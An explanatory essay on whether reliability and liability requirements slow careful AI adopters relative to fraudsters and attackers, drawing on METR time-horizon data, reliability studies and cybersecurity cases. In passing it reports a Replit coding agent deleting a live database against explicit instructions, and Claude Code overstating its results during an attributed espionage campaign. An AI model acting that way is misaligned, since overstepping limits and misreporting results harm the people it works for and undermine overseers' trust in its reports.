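# Do reliability, liability and safety requirements put careful AI developers and users at a disadvantage?

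## What is the claimed handicap, and who is said to bear it?

AI systems make mistakes, and the consequences for the people who use them vary greatly. Hospitals, banks and armed forces usually have to show that a system is dependable before they rely on it, because its errors can lead to deaths, financial losses, lawsuits or the loss of a licence. Criminals and some businesses with little to lose can use systems that work only some of the time. A governor of the US Federal Reserve, several security researchers and at least one leading AI company have argued that this difference slows careful organisations down relative to everyone else.

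Suppose a fraudster and a bank use the same voice model, which gets through 95 of every 100 phone calls without a serious blunder (the figures are invented). The fraudster uses it to call 10,000 people while posing as their bank. In 500 of those calls the model blunders and the person hangs up, which costs the fraudster almost nothing. The bank uses it to answer calls from 10,000 of its own customers and carry out their instructions. Its 500 blunders lead to payments to the wrong account, customers who cannot reach their savings, and letters from the regulator. If the model got through only 5 of every 100 calls, the bank would not use it with customers, but the fraudster would still want it, since 500 convincing calls at almost no cost may be worth a good deal.

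In a speech to the New York Fed, *Deepfakes and the AI Arms Race in Bank Cybersecurity*, Barr (2025) contrasted fraudsters with banks. Fraudsters target many victims, need only a few successes, and lose little when an attempt fails. Banks have to review and test their defences rigorously, which slows deployment, and a single failure can be very expensive. In one of Barr's cases, from 2024, a deepfake (an AI-generated imitation) of the chief financial officer of the engineering firm Arup reportedly persuaded an employee on a video call to transfer $25 million. In another, a caller imitating the voice of Ferrari's chief executive failed because the executive who answered asked a personal question that only the real man could answer, but an attacker who fails like that can try another company.

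### Careful and unconstrained actors

A *careful actor* is a developer or user that must show an AI system is dependable before relying on it, because it has a lot at stake, or because the law or its own policy requires it. An *unconstrained actor* loses little when its AI fails, and no rule requires it to check the system first. The careful actor faces a *reliability requirement*, meaning that it can use a system only if the system succeeds often enough, predictably enough and without severe failures. A system can meet one part of this requirement and miss another. For example, a model that errs once in a thousand cases may be unusable if that one error empties an account. Staff may still be able to use a model with a mediocre average success rate if they know which cases it gets wrong and handle those themselves.

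The kind of error matters as well as the number. Security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's network for intrusions, can review and discard a false alarm, but a missed attack harms them far more. One participant in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), a study of how such teams regard language models, therefore wanted developers to tune the models to favour false alarms over missed attacks.

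An *adoption lag* is the time between one actor's useful deployment of an AI capability and another's. Experimenting doesn't count as useful deployment, so a gang that starts playing with voice cloning in January and first makes money from it in June adopted it in June.

Few real actors are at either extreme. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, agrees that attackers tolerate failure better than defenders do, but adds that a failed attack can reveal the attacker's intentions, tools and infrastructure. Attackers who want to stay hidden inside a network may also have to succeed many times, because defenders keep finding and expelling them. A spy agency in that position has its own reasons to test its software before using it. The sharp contrast between fraudster and bank holds best for attacks that are cheap, numerous and hard to trace.

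Writers have placed the handicap on different kinds of organisation. Barr argues that banks bear it. The security practitioner Rosenquist, in *Why Cyber Attackers Benefit More from AI Technology than Defenders*, places it on network defenders, who have to wait for design, testing and vetting while attackers pick up risky, unvetted tools because they do not much care if the tools cause harm. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) raises a related worry that states under intense military competition may field a new technology during the early period when errors are most likely. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, applies the argument to AI developers in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). If one developer paused to build safeguards while others pressed on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic added that this had not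 yet happened.

### Where a reliability requirement comes from

The simplest source of the claimed handicap is the organisation's own potential losses, which give it reason to be careful even without regulation. Defensive software runs inside the systems it protects, so a bad release can cause the same kind of damage as an attack. Lohn's example is the 2024 update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed computers and grounded airlines. Rosenquist imagines an AI filter against scam messages that deletes important mail or that hackers hijack.

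*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026), a formal model of when firms replace staff with AI, shows how such worries enter a decision. The model adds the risks of unreliability, rule-breaking and reputational damage, weighted by the firm's sensitivity to risk, to the direct cost of using AI. The firm then gives the work to whichever option, human or machine, has the lowest total. Two firms offered the same AI at the same price can therefore choose differently. The paper does not derive its risk terms from regulation, liability or insurance, so it describes the mechanism without estimating how strong it is.

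Legal duties require organisations to check a system before using it, and liability gives them a reason to check by making them pay if the system does harm. In *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (2025), participants from several professions described the pressure of liability. One said that clients hold the lawyer alone responsible for any mistake. Another asked whether the AI or the doctor would be responsible for a wrong diagnosis, and the study suggests that such uncertainty can itself deter people from using AI. Participants were more optimistic about low-stakes uses. The same organisation can therefore be careful when it uses AI to set bail or prescribe drugs and fairly relaxed when it uses AI to draft meeting notes.

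An organisation can also bind itself. The best-known examples are the *safety frameworks* of AI companies, published policies on which safeguards a company will have in place as its models grow more capable. Most require the company to have stricter protections ready if a model gains a certain dangerous ability, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published fairly detailed frameworks by the time of the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), and sixteen companies had announced plans to write similar ones. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that in the first version of its framework, from 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time.

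These voluntary policies differ from the other two sources in whom they protect. A bank that tests its payment software saves its own money, while a developer that holds back a model until it can block questions about weapons mostly protects strangers and gains less itself. Developers can also revise these policies. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) rewrote its own to separate the measures it would take whatever its rivals did from those it recommended for the whole industry. Meanwhile, California, New York and the EU have moved to legally require the leading developers to publish such frameworks.

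How a requirement could be removed depends on where it comes from. A legislature can repeal a legal duty and a company can rewrite its policy, but neither change would reduce what a bank loses when it sends a payment to the wrong recipient.

### A requirement or plain slowness?

Large organisations adopt new technology slowly for many reasons unrelated to whether it works, including procurement queues, old software, annual budgets and internal politics. People often blame the delay on safety or regulation.

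Lohn lists defenders' need for reliability and their greater bureaucracy as separate advantages for attackers. Defenders' systems must stay up, and their updates must not break things. Defenders also face long acquisition procedures, slow hiring, and sign-off for steps as small as wiping a compromised laptop, while an intruder needs no approval to load an AI tool onto a classified network. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a paper on giving defenders earlier access to AI, similarly separates distrust of unreliable AI, and the rules that distrust produces, from gaps in an organisation's practical readiness to use AI.

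A rough test is to imagine that the system became provably and perfectly reliable overnight. Any delay that would remain is slowness. Much of the delay in *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), an interview study of critical infrastructure operators, would probably remain in that case. One interviewee blamed five-year planning cycles, another blamed a four-year regulatory cycle in which a company misses any investment it fails to foresee early, and a third blamed the cost of an approved tool. Meanwhile, staff had turned to AI products their employers had not approved, as a stopgap until the official version arrived. The staff evidently found these products good enough, but that does not prove the products would have passed a proper check, because an employee who quietly uses a chatbot does not bear the company's risk.

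The two causes are also linked. Doubts about reliability lead to rules, the rules need people to administer them, and the resulting queue remains after the doubts are resolved. But the two causes need different remedies. Lohn suggests that an organisation could automatically approve new releases in an already approved product line, which would reduce paperwork but would not make the software more reliable. Better testing tools, or patches that engineers can install without a restart, address reliability itself.

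Some delay belongs to neither category. Rosenquist notes that companies buy security tools in response to a problem, so even a flawless defensive product would arrive only after attackers had succeeded somewhere.

### Four claims in one

The thesis combines four claims, and evidence for one does little to support the others. The claims are that the reliability requirement delays adoption, that rivals avoid the requirement, that the resulting gap matters in the competition between the two sides, and that nobody can close the gap while the requirement stands.

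The evidence that caution delays adoption is mixed. Earlier studies of security operations centres found that worries about reliability kept adoption low. Yet many participants in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* were strongly willing to adopt language models with those worries unresolved, because attackers would not wait. They were reporting willingness, not actual use, and most of them insisted on keeping a human in the loop. But a human check is one way to meet a requirement without waiting for a better model. How long a careful actor has to wait depends on its reliability threshold, the success rate above which using a system is worthwhile. Caution also varies by type of AI. According to a US Treasury report summarised by the ABA Banking Journal (2024), banks had used AI against fraud and cyberattacks for years but were cautious about generative AI.

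Some rivals escape the requirement more than others. A fraudster escapes it almost entirely, but a competing bank under the same supervisor does not, and if both banks move slowly, neither falls behind the other. AI developers are somewhere in between. Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own, and rivals that bear a similar burden gain less from Anthropic's. Hackers differ too, since Lohn expects the cyber units of Western democracies to face more red tape than criminals do.

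A real gap may have little practical effect. Several experts on a conference panel reported in Axios' *AI's threat to your money* (2026) thought that fraudsters were already ahead of the banks. That could mean that fraudsters have better fake voices or that losses are rising, but only the losses would show who is winning. *Asymmetry by Design* gives a reason to expect harm in cybersecurity, where skilled adversaries can exploit software flaws that may stay undiscovered and unpatched while defenders lag. A month's delay could matter there, but it would hardly affect a hospital choosing transcription software.

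The strongest of the four claims is that the handicap is structural, meaning that the gap cannot close while the requirement stands. Several writers who describe the asymmetry don't go this far. Rosenquist, in his predictions for 2026, expected defensive tools to restore some balance by the end of the year. Barr wants to raise attackers' costs and lower defenders' costs, which makes sense only if policy can change the gap. Lohn thinks AI could help defenders test their own updates, which would make the demand for reliability easier to meet. One version of the structural claim is consistent with these points. Careful actors might catch up on each tool and then fall behind on the next, as long as testing takes any time. But this recurring lag can also shrink, possibly until it no longer matters.

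### Races to the bottom and to the top

The handicap matters most to AI developers because they hope competition will raise safety standards. In a *race to the bottom*, competitors cut corners on safety because each gains from speed and bears only part of the harm. In a *race to the top*, one company's higher safety standards push its rivals to match them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made this idea central to the company's purpose. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, explains that the pressure is meant to come through the market, not from building safe AI faster than others can build the unsafe kind. For instance, when a recruit joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies then usually take an interest in the practice.

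Amodei also concedes that commercial pressure towards the bottom is very real, and that the upward pull is stronger when the careful company leads the field. If caution makes a company lose its lead, the company will have less influence on how careful its competitors are. Holden Karnofsky raised this problem in the Carnegie paper, warning that rules which bind only some developers "could end up disadvantaging responsible actors" (the passage reappears in the discussion under his *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). He proposed an escape clause that would release a company from its commitments if a developer not bound by them came close to building more capable models.

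These claims assume that we can tell which actors are careful. Supervisors and courts hold banks and hospitals to that standard, at least in part. AI companies mostly call themselves careful, and only their conduct can justify the label: what they tested, what they held back and for how long, and whether they kept to their policies once doing so became expensive. Critics already call Anthropic's 2026 policy revision a broken promise, while Karnofsky replies that he had always expected the policy to change a great deal.

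## How much delay does a demand for reliability create?

How long a careful actor has to wait for a usable system depends first on its reliability threshold, which follows from a short calculation. Suppose that each success with an AI system earns an amount B, that each failure costs an amount L, and that the system succeeds with probability p. An average use then brings in pB − (1 − p)L, which is more than zero when

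p > L / (B + L)

The success rate above which the system is worth using depends only on the ratio of L, the loss from a failure, to B, the gain from a success. That threshold is 50% if L equals B, 80% if L is four times B, and 99% if L is 99 times B.

A fraudster who earns 100 from a success and loses 1 on a failure has a threshold of 1/101, or about 1% (again, the figures are invented). A bank that earns 1 by handling a customer's request correctly and loses 100 by getting it wrong has a threshold of 100/101, or about 99%. With the same model and a 90% success rate, on average the fraudster makes almost 90 per attempt and the bank loses about 9 per request.

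This calculation compares using the AI with doing nothing. Most banks already employ people to do the work, so the AI has to leave the bank better off than they do. A clerk who gets 99.5% of requests right and costs 0.3 per request earns the bank an average profit of about 0.2 on each, and the AI has to succeed about 99.2% of the time to match that. Human error can also lower the success rate the AI needs. If the clerk gets only 98.5% right, the bank loses money on average, and if it has to offer the service anyway, an AI that gets 98.3% right would save it money.

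The formula also treats every failure as equally bad, so a bank that could not survive one enormous error will want a higher success rate than the formula gives for its average loss.

### Retries and long chains

Unconstrained actors often get more than one attempt. If each attempt at an attack has a 5% chance of working, regardless of how the others went, the chance that 60 attempts all fail is 0.95^60, or about 5%, so at least one succeeds about 95% of the time. Careful actors more often have to get a whole sequence right. If a process has 60 steps and the AI performs each one correctly 99% of the time, it completes the whole process only 0.99^60, or about 55%, of the time. To complete 99% of such processes, it could fail on only about one step in 6,000.

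Both results assume independence, but the evidence on AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools) contradicts that assumption. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives them tasks that it has also timed skilled people doing. In 2025 it estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, meaning that it would succeed half the time on tasks that take a person that long. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks near that length, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

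If GPT-5 had an independent 50% chance on each attempt, six attempts would solve a task 98% of the time. But with a third of the tasks out of its reach, no number of attempts could push the rate much above two thirds. Retrying therefore helps an attacker with one particular target much less than it would if attempts were independent. It helps more when the attacker can move on to somebody else, as the fraudster with 10,000 phone numbers can.

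The same finding is partly good news for careful actors, because they can test a model to find the tasks it always fails and give those to staff. Random failures are much harder to plan around.

In long chains of steps, the lack of independence between errors seems to make reliability worse. A newsletter by TinyFish describes a synthesis of 27 papers which found that agents seldom notice an early mistake and reverse it. The mistake then spoils later steps, and the chance of finishing a long task cleanly falls faster than a constant error rate per step would predict.

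### From a success rate to a waiting time

To turn a reliability threshold into months of delay, we need to know how quickly AI systems become more reliable. For each model, METR fits an S-shaped curve that predicts the success rate on a task from the time the task takes a person. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the predicted success rate is 50%, and the 80% horizon, which is shorter, is the length at which it is 80%. Both horizons are measured in human working time, not in how long the AI runs, which is usually much shorter.

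Suppose one user accepts a 50% success rate and another needs 80%. The second user has to wait until some later model's 80% horizon reaches the length that today's 50% horizon has already reached. If both horizons double at the same pace,

delay = doubling time × log2(50% horizon / 80% horizon)

where the logarithm counts the doublings that separate the two horizons. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, put the doubling time at 131 days for models released since 2023 and at 89 days for those released since 2024.

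METR first estimated the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 14.5 hours, and people still quote that figure. On 3 March METR corrected a mistake that had made its fitted curves too shallow. For strong models, the mistake had raised the 50% horizon and lowered the 80% horizon, which exaggerated the gap between them, the gap that matters here. METR (2026), a post on its modelling choices, gives a corrected 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, and the details of a related test imply an 80% horizon of just over an hour. For GPT-5, tdo (2025), a forum post in *tdko's Shortform*, gives both of METR's original estimates.

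| Estimate | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Doublings between them | Delay at 89 days per doubling | Delay at 131 days per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, original estimate | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 2.5 | 7 months | 11 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6, corrected | 11 h 59 min | just over 1 h | about 3.4 | 10 months | 15 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6, counting every task under 15 minutes as a success | about 9 h | just over 2 h | about 2.1 | 6 months | 9 months |

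The last row comes from an experiment in METR's post. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed tasks that should have been very easy, which flattened the fitted curve. When METR replaced those failures with successes, the 80% horizon almost doubled, but the 50% horizon fell to 9 hours, even though the change only improved the model's results. Other reasonable ways of fitting the curve also narrow the gap between the two horizons.

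We can check the formula against actual model releases. In METR's January estimates, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a 50% horizon of 60 minutes. Opus 4.6, released one year later, had an 80% horizon of roughly the same length. A user who wanted help with one-hour tasks and insisted on 80% reliability would have waited about twelve months longer than a user who accepted 50%, which is within the range in the table.

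The uncertainty is still large. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge it. Some errors would not change the ratio between the two horizons. If METR's human testers were all slower than typical professionals, for example, both horizons would be too long by the same factor. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that such a systematic error could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

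Other errors don't cancel out, and several make the delay look too long. METR suspects that noise in its estimates of task length raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks 2 to 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for AI. When an 80% horizon falls in that range, as GPT-5's did, a small shortfall in ability can produce a large ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons, which the formula converts into too many months of delay.

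The delay may be longer for real work, since METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A 33-fold difference is about five doublings, which would add 15 to 22 months. But Naam's benchmark figures were converted from a composite index, and no person could complete some of the requests made at work either, which may account for part of the difference. The shortfall also affects everyone who gives an AI messy work, so it lengthens the careful actor's lag only to the extent that unconstrained actors have tidier tasks.

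The type of task can matter as much as the model. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI's finding that its agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs, completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, and failed 75% of complex inference coding tasks (work on the software that runs finished models). A user with an 80% threshold would be almost ready to hand over the checks but far from ready to delegate the coding.

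### Thresholds above 80%

An 80% success rate is far below what the bank in the example needs. METR (2026) noted in a January post on the limits of its method that some tasks need a success rate of 98% or more before automating them is worthwhile, especially where failures are serious and hard to spot. Under the threshold formula, 98% is the break-even success rate when a failure costs 49 times what a success earns.

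METR does not publish a 99% horizon because it cannot measure one with its present tasks. It would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length. These would have to be very short, since current models reach 99% only on short work, and almost free of errors. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's measured 99% horizon would be zero.

METR nevertheless expects the true 99% horizon to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because METR derives both horizons from one curve with only two adjustable numbers. The 80% horizon is therefore not an independent measurement, and a better score on very hard tasks can even lower it.

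If we accept METR's curve anyway, we can combine it with the threshold formula. In METR's model, the horizon at success rate p equals the 50% horizon multiplied by (1/p − 1)^(1/β), where β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For a user exactly at the threshold, 1/p − 1 is B/L. The wait, compared with a user whose threshold is 50%, is therefore

delay = (doubling time / β) × log2(L / B)

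Each tenfold rise in the cost of failure, relative to the value of success, lengthens the delay by the same amount. That amount is between ten months and two years, depending on which of the two Opus 4.6 curves in the table and which of the two doubling times is used. The bank, whose failures cost a hundred times what its successes earn, would wait between 20 months and four years longer than a user with a 50% threshold.

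These figures extrapolate well beyond the data. The corrected curve for Opus 4.6 implies a 99% horizon of under 20 seconds of human work, and at that length a handful of odd failures on trivial tasks determines the estimate. The formula is more useful for showing how the wait grows than for predicting its exact length. The wait rises with the logarithm of the stakes, so a bank whose errors are a hundred times more expensive does not wait a hundred times longer.

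### Do more capable models become more reliable?

METR's measure treats reliability as something that comes with greater capability. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton tested that assumption in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). They ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. From GAIA, they used 165 general assistant tasks that involve web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning. The other benchmark, τ-bench, simulates customer service, with refunds and changed bookings. They used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

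The team ran each task five times. It also reworded the instructions, made software tools fail 20% of the time, changed the format of the data, and asked each model afterwards how confident it was. From the results it calculated twelve metrics in four groups:

- Consistency covers whether repeated runs give the same outcome, follow a similar path and use similar resources.
- Robustness covers how well performance holds up when instructions, tools or data formats change.
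- Predictability covers whether the model's confidence matches its record and separates its successes from its failures.
- Safety covers how often the model breaks a rule, such as charging the wrong amount, and how severe the violation is.

The team designed these metrics to be independent of raw accuracy. Outcome consistency, for instance, is the average across tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of a task's runs that succeeded. A model scores 1 on a task if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

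Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. causaLens' *What makes AI Agents Reliable?* quotes rates from an earlier version of the study, which covered 14 models. In that version, accuracy on GAIA rose by about 0.21 a year (on a scale from 0 to 1), and reliability by about 0.03.

Some parts of reliability improved more than others. Recent models have confidence that matches their success rate much more closely, and they break rules less often. But models that could solve a task often failed to solve it again, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. On GAIA, models got no better at identifying which of their own answers were wrong, and some of the newest got worse. This may be the most disappointing result for a careful actor, because a model that can predict when it is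 likely to fail can pass those cases to a person.

The study's limits affect how much delay we should infer from it. It covers two benchmarks, one of them very small, with one software setup per benchmark and an AI judge for the safety scores. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that the choice and weighting of the metrics is partly a matter of judgement. Most models already scored near the maximum when tools failed or data formats changed, so those parts of the overall score had little room to rise. The metrics also set accuracy aside, so users may see fewer failures even when the reliability score is flat. A model that goes from 50% to 90% accuracy makes a fifth as many mistakes, even if those mistakes are no easier to predict.

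### Is the lag constant or growing?

If β and the doubling time stay the same, the lag in months is constant, but the difference in the length of tasks the two users can do grows every year. With GPT-5, a user with an 80% threshold was limited to tasks of about 25 minutes, while a user with a 50% threshold could try tasks of over two hours. With Opus 4.6, the limits were about one hour and twelve hours.

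METR's data give some support to a constant β. When METR compared ways of fitting the curve, giving every model the same slope predicted unseen results best. With a common slope, the lag would shrink if progress sped up, and progress appears to have sped up. The doubling time was 196 days when measured from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024.

The gap between the two horizons in the table is wider for Opus 4.6 than for GPT-5, which suggests that the lag is growing. But the two estimates used different sets of tasks, and the gap no longer widens once we remove Opus 4.6's failures on easy tasks. METR has good reason to treat those failures as a distortion when measuring how capable a model is. They matter to a bank, though, because it is hard to automate routine payments with a model that occasionally fails a five-minute task, even if it can handle twelve-hour projects.

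The Princeton results also suggest a growing lag, at least for agents that have to work unattended. According to 4o4 AI's summary of their essay about the study, the researchers noted that extending the recent trend in a straight line would bring reliability to 100% within three years. They instead expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be as hard as the one before, which METR's curve also implies at high success rates.

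METR's newest results suggest that the delay depends on whether a computer can check the work. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the time horizon measurements in November with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities kept improving exponentially, but models remained weaker on tasks where success is a matter of judgement (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). When the models designed evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful.

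This evidence suggests that a user who needs 80% reliability on checkable work lags one who needs 50% by six to fifteen months, with no firm sign that the lag is growing. For 99% reliability or work that calls for judgement, the lag is probably longer and may be growing, but the measurements are too limited to estimate it.

### The cost of proof

A careful actor has to wait for a system to become reliable and also show that it is. Suppose a system fails with probability q on each trial. The chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − q)^n. To be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below q, we need this chance to be 5% or less, which requires about 3/q trials with no failures.

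Showing a failure rate below 1% therefore takes about 300 clean trials, which matches METR's figure of 300 tasks per band. Showing a rate below one in a thousand takes 3,000 trials, and below one in a million takes three million. A single failure along the way raises the number of trials needed to about 4.7/q. METR usually runs each task only six to eight times, and eight successes out of eight are still compatible with a true failure rate of about 30%.

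A system that only just meets the requirement will probably fail the test. A system whose true failure rate is half the permitted rate has about a 22% chance of getting through 3/q trials without a failure, and one whose rate is a tenth of the permitted rate has about a 74% chance. A careful actor may therefore have to wait for a system several times more reliable than it needs, just to prove that the system meets the requirement.

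Self-driving cars are the best-known case. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, calculated how much test driving it would take to show that driverless cars are safe. To show with 95% confidence that its cars were no worse than the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars running day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years. To estimate the cars' fatality rate to within 20%, the same fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years. The study concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before the cars went into use. A decade later, Waymo had covered well over 100 million driverless miles and was already selling rides in its cars.

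Software trials take much less time than road miles. METR runs about 1,000 attempts to evaluate a model, which should take about a day but in practice takes one to two weeks because it has to fix broken tasks and check for cheating. Proving reliability might therefore add weeks of delay when a computer can score the results. When a person has to judge each result, 3,000 trials at ten minutes each take 500 hours of work.

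Evidence of reliability also goes out of date. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that it holds only for the configuration that the tests covered. When a company changes the model, the prompt or a connected tool, it has to test the affected parts again. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5. A bank that needed three months to approve a model, and started when Opus 4.5 came out, would finish about two weeks after Opus 4.6 replaced it. It would then have to choose between using the older model and starting again.

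### Meeting the requirement without a better model

This assumes that the careful actor uses the AI's output as is. The actor can also make failures rarer or less damaging by changing how it uses the system. Because the wait depends on the ratio L/B, cutting the loss from a failure tenfold saves as much time as a tenfold increase would add.

The most direct method is to check the output. Suppose the bank's model is right 95% of the time, so the bank loses about 4 per request. If a check costs 0.1 per request and catches 90% of the errors before they do harm, the bank makes about 0.35 per request, and its threshold falls from 99% to about 92%. Checking works well when it is much easier than doing the work, as with code that has to pass a set of tests. It works less well for legal advice or medical diagnosis, where a proper check can take nearly as long as the work. Using a second AI as the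 checker helps less than multiplying the two error rates would suggest, since agents built on the same model tended to fail together in experiments cited by Pan and colleagues.

Another method is to make actions reversible. If the bank holds each AI-made payment for a day and can then recall nine out of ten wrong ones, an average failure costs about 10 instead of 100, and the threshold falls to about 91%. This slows service and adds the expense of building a way to undo each action. Some actions, such as disclosing a customer's records, cannot be undone. Limits on what the AI can do also have to be enforced outside the model. Rabanser and colleagues describe how an AI coding assistant from the company Replit deleted a live database despite explicit instructions not to. Pan and colleagues recommend restricting an agent's permissions as if it were an untrusted account and adding controls it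 cannot waive.

An organisation can also widen an AI's autonomy in stages. A bank might let a model handle payments below a small limit and raise the limit as its record grows. At 1,000 payments a day, three days without an error would be enough to show a failure rate below one in a thousand. Large organisations have an advantage because they accumulate evidence faster. But a record on small, routine payments is weak evidence about large, unusual ones, and some of the earlier evidence no longer applies when the model is updated. Each stage also takes time, so staging spreads the delay out without removing it.

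Finally, a person can approve each output before it takes effect. If a task takes an employee 60 minutes and reviewing the AI's attempt takes 15, the AI saves time on average when more than 25% of its attempts are right, assuming the reviewer catches every mistake. At an 80% success rate, the average task takes 27 minutes, including the time to redo failures. Rabanser and colleagues attribute the wide adoption of AI coding assistants, despite their imperfect reliability, to human review. They note that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks but fails unpredictably on the rest can be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when working on its own.

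Sign-off takes a reviewer's time and attention. METR points out that a model that needs half as many human interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention takes longer. Reviewers may also come to trust the model and approve its output without really looking. Reviewing only the doubtful cases would save a lot of time, but it requires a model that can identify its own doubtful answers, and the Princeton team found that this ability had barely improved on GAIA. Sign-off also limits volume. An employee who needs 15 minutes per output can approve about 30 a day, while a fraudster's system can make 10,000 calls that nobody checks.

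## Do attackers adopt AI faster than defenders?

Cybersecurity is a good place to compare attackers and defenders, because both look for the same flaws in the same software and can use the same AI models to find them. A *vulnerability* is a flaw that lets an outsider misuse a program, an *exploit* is code or a technique that takes advantage of it, and a *patch* is the developer's fix. Defenders have to find a vulnerability, confirm that it is real, write a patch and get people to install it, while an attacker needs one working exploit against someone who has not finished those steps.

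### What a mistake costs each side

Lohn collected nine arguments that cyber conflict favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders. He expects AI to strengthen some and weaken others, with no single answer overall. On reliability, he notes that users tolerate few restarts and that service contracts limit network downtime. This limits how often defenders can change their systems, even if AI could produce a new defence every hour.

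Microsoft estimated that a bad CrowdStrike update took down 8.5 million Windows machines in July 2024. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in less than an hour and a half, but many machines could not restart until somebody repaired them by hand. The company had sent the update to customers everywhere at once, and afterwards promised to release such updates in stages. An organisation that lets an AI write and install its patches without testing them runs the same risk.

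AI errors also create work for attackers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign, which Anthropic attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group, that used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations. SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), a news report on the campaign, puts the model's share of the work at 80 to 90%. But the model often overstated its results, and some of the login details it reported did not work. The operators had to check its output before relying on it, which Anthropic saw as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

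Checking results was much easier for these operators than it is for most defenders. An attacker can test a stolen password by trying to log in, and a failed attempt does the attacker little harm unless it sets off an alarm. Someone checking a patch has to confirm that it closes the hole and breaks nothing else on thousands of differently configured computers.

### Project Glasswing

The best public measure of how quickly defenders can use a capable model to make software safer is Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started on 7 April 2026. Anthropic considered the hacking abilities of its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, too dangerous for general release. It gave access to about 50 organisations that maintain important software, so that they could fix their flaws before attackers had a similar model.

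According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Several partners told Anthropic that they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code is public and often maintained by volunteers. The model had found 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities there and rated 6,202 of them high or critical.

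A person then had to check each candidate. Six outside security firms did most of this work. They reproduced the flaw, reassessed its severity, looked for an existing fix and wrote a report for the maintainers. By May, the firms and Anthropic had examined 1,752 of the candidates that the model had rated high or critical. Of these, 1,587 (90.6%) were real, and 1,094 (62.4%) were as severe as the model had estimated.

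The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, notes that by 22 May Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 vulnerabilities to the maintainers of 281 projects and could confirm patches for only 97, or 6%. The maintainers seem to have dealt with the most serious bugs first, since they had patched 75 of the 530 rated high or critical severity, or 14%, but only about 2% of the rest.

Anthropic reported that serious bugs took two weeks to patch on average, but that figure presumably leaves out bugs that were still unpatched, including the slowest to fix. Several maintainers said they were severely short of capacity, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Anthropic said the project was still young, since maintainers customarily get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and that it had probably missed some patches released without an announcement.

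The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, rejected the popular belief that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. He found it strange that almost none of the flaws had patches, and wrote that there was "something fishy about the data". His main complaint was that Anthropic withheld the details and expected people to trust it.

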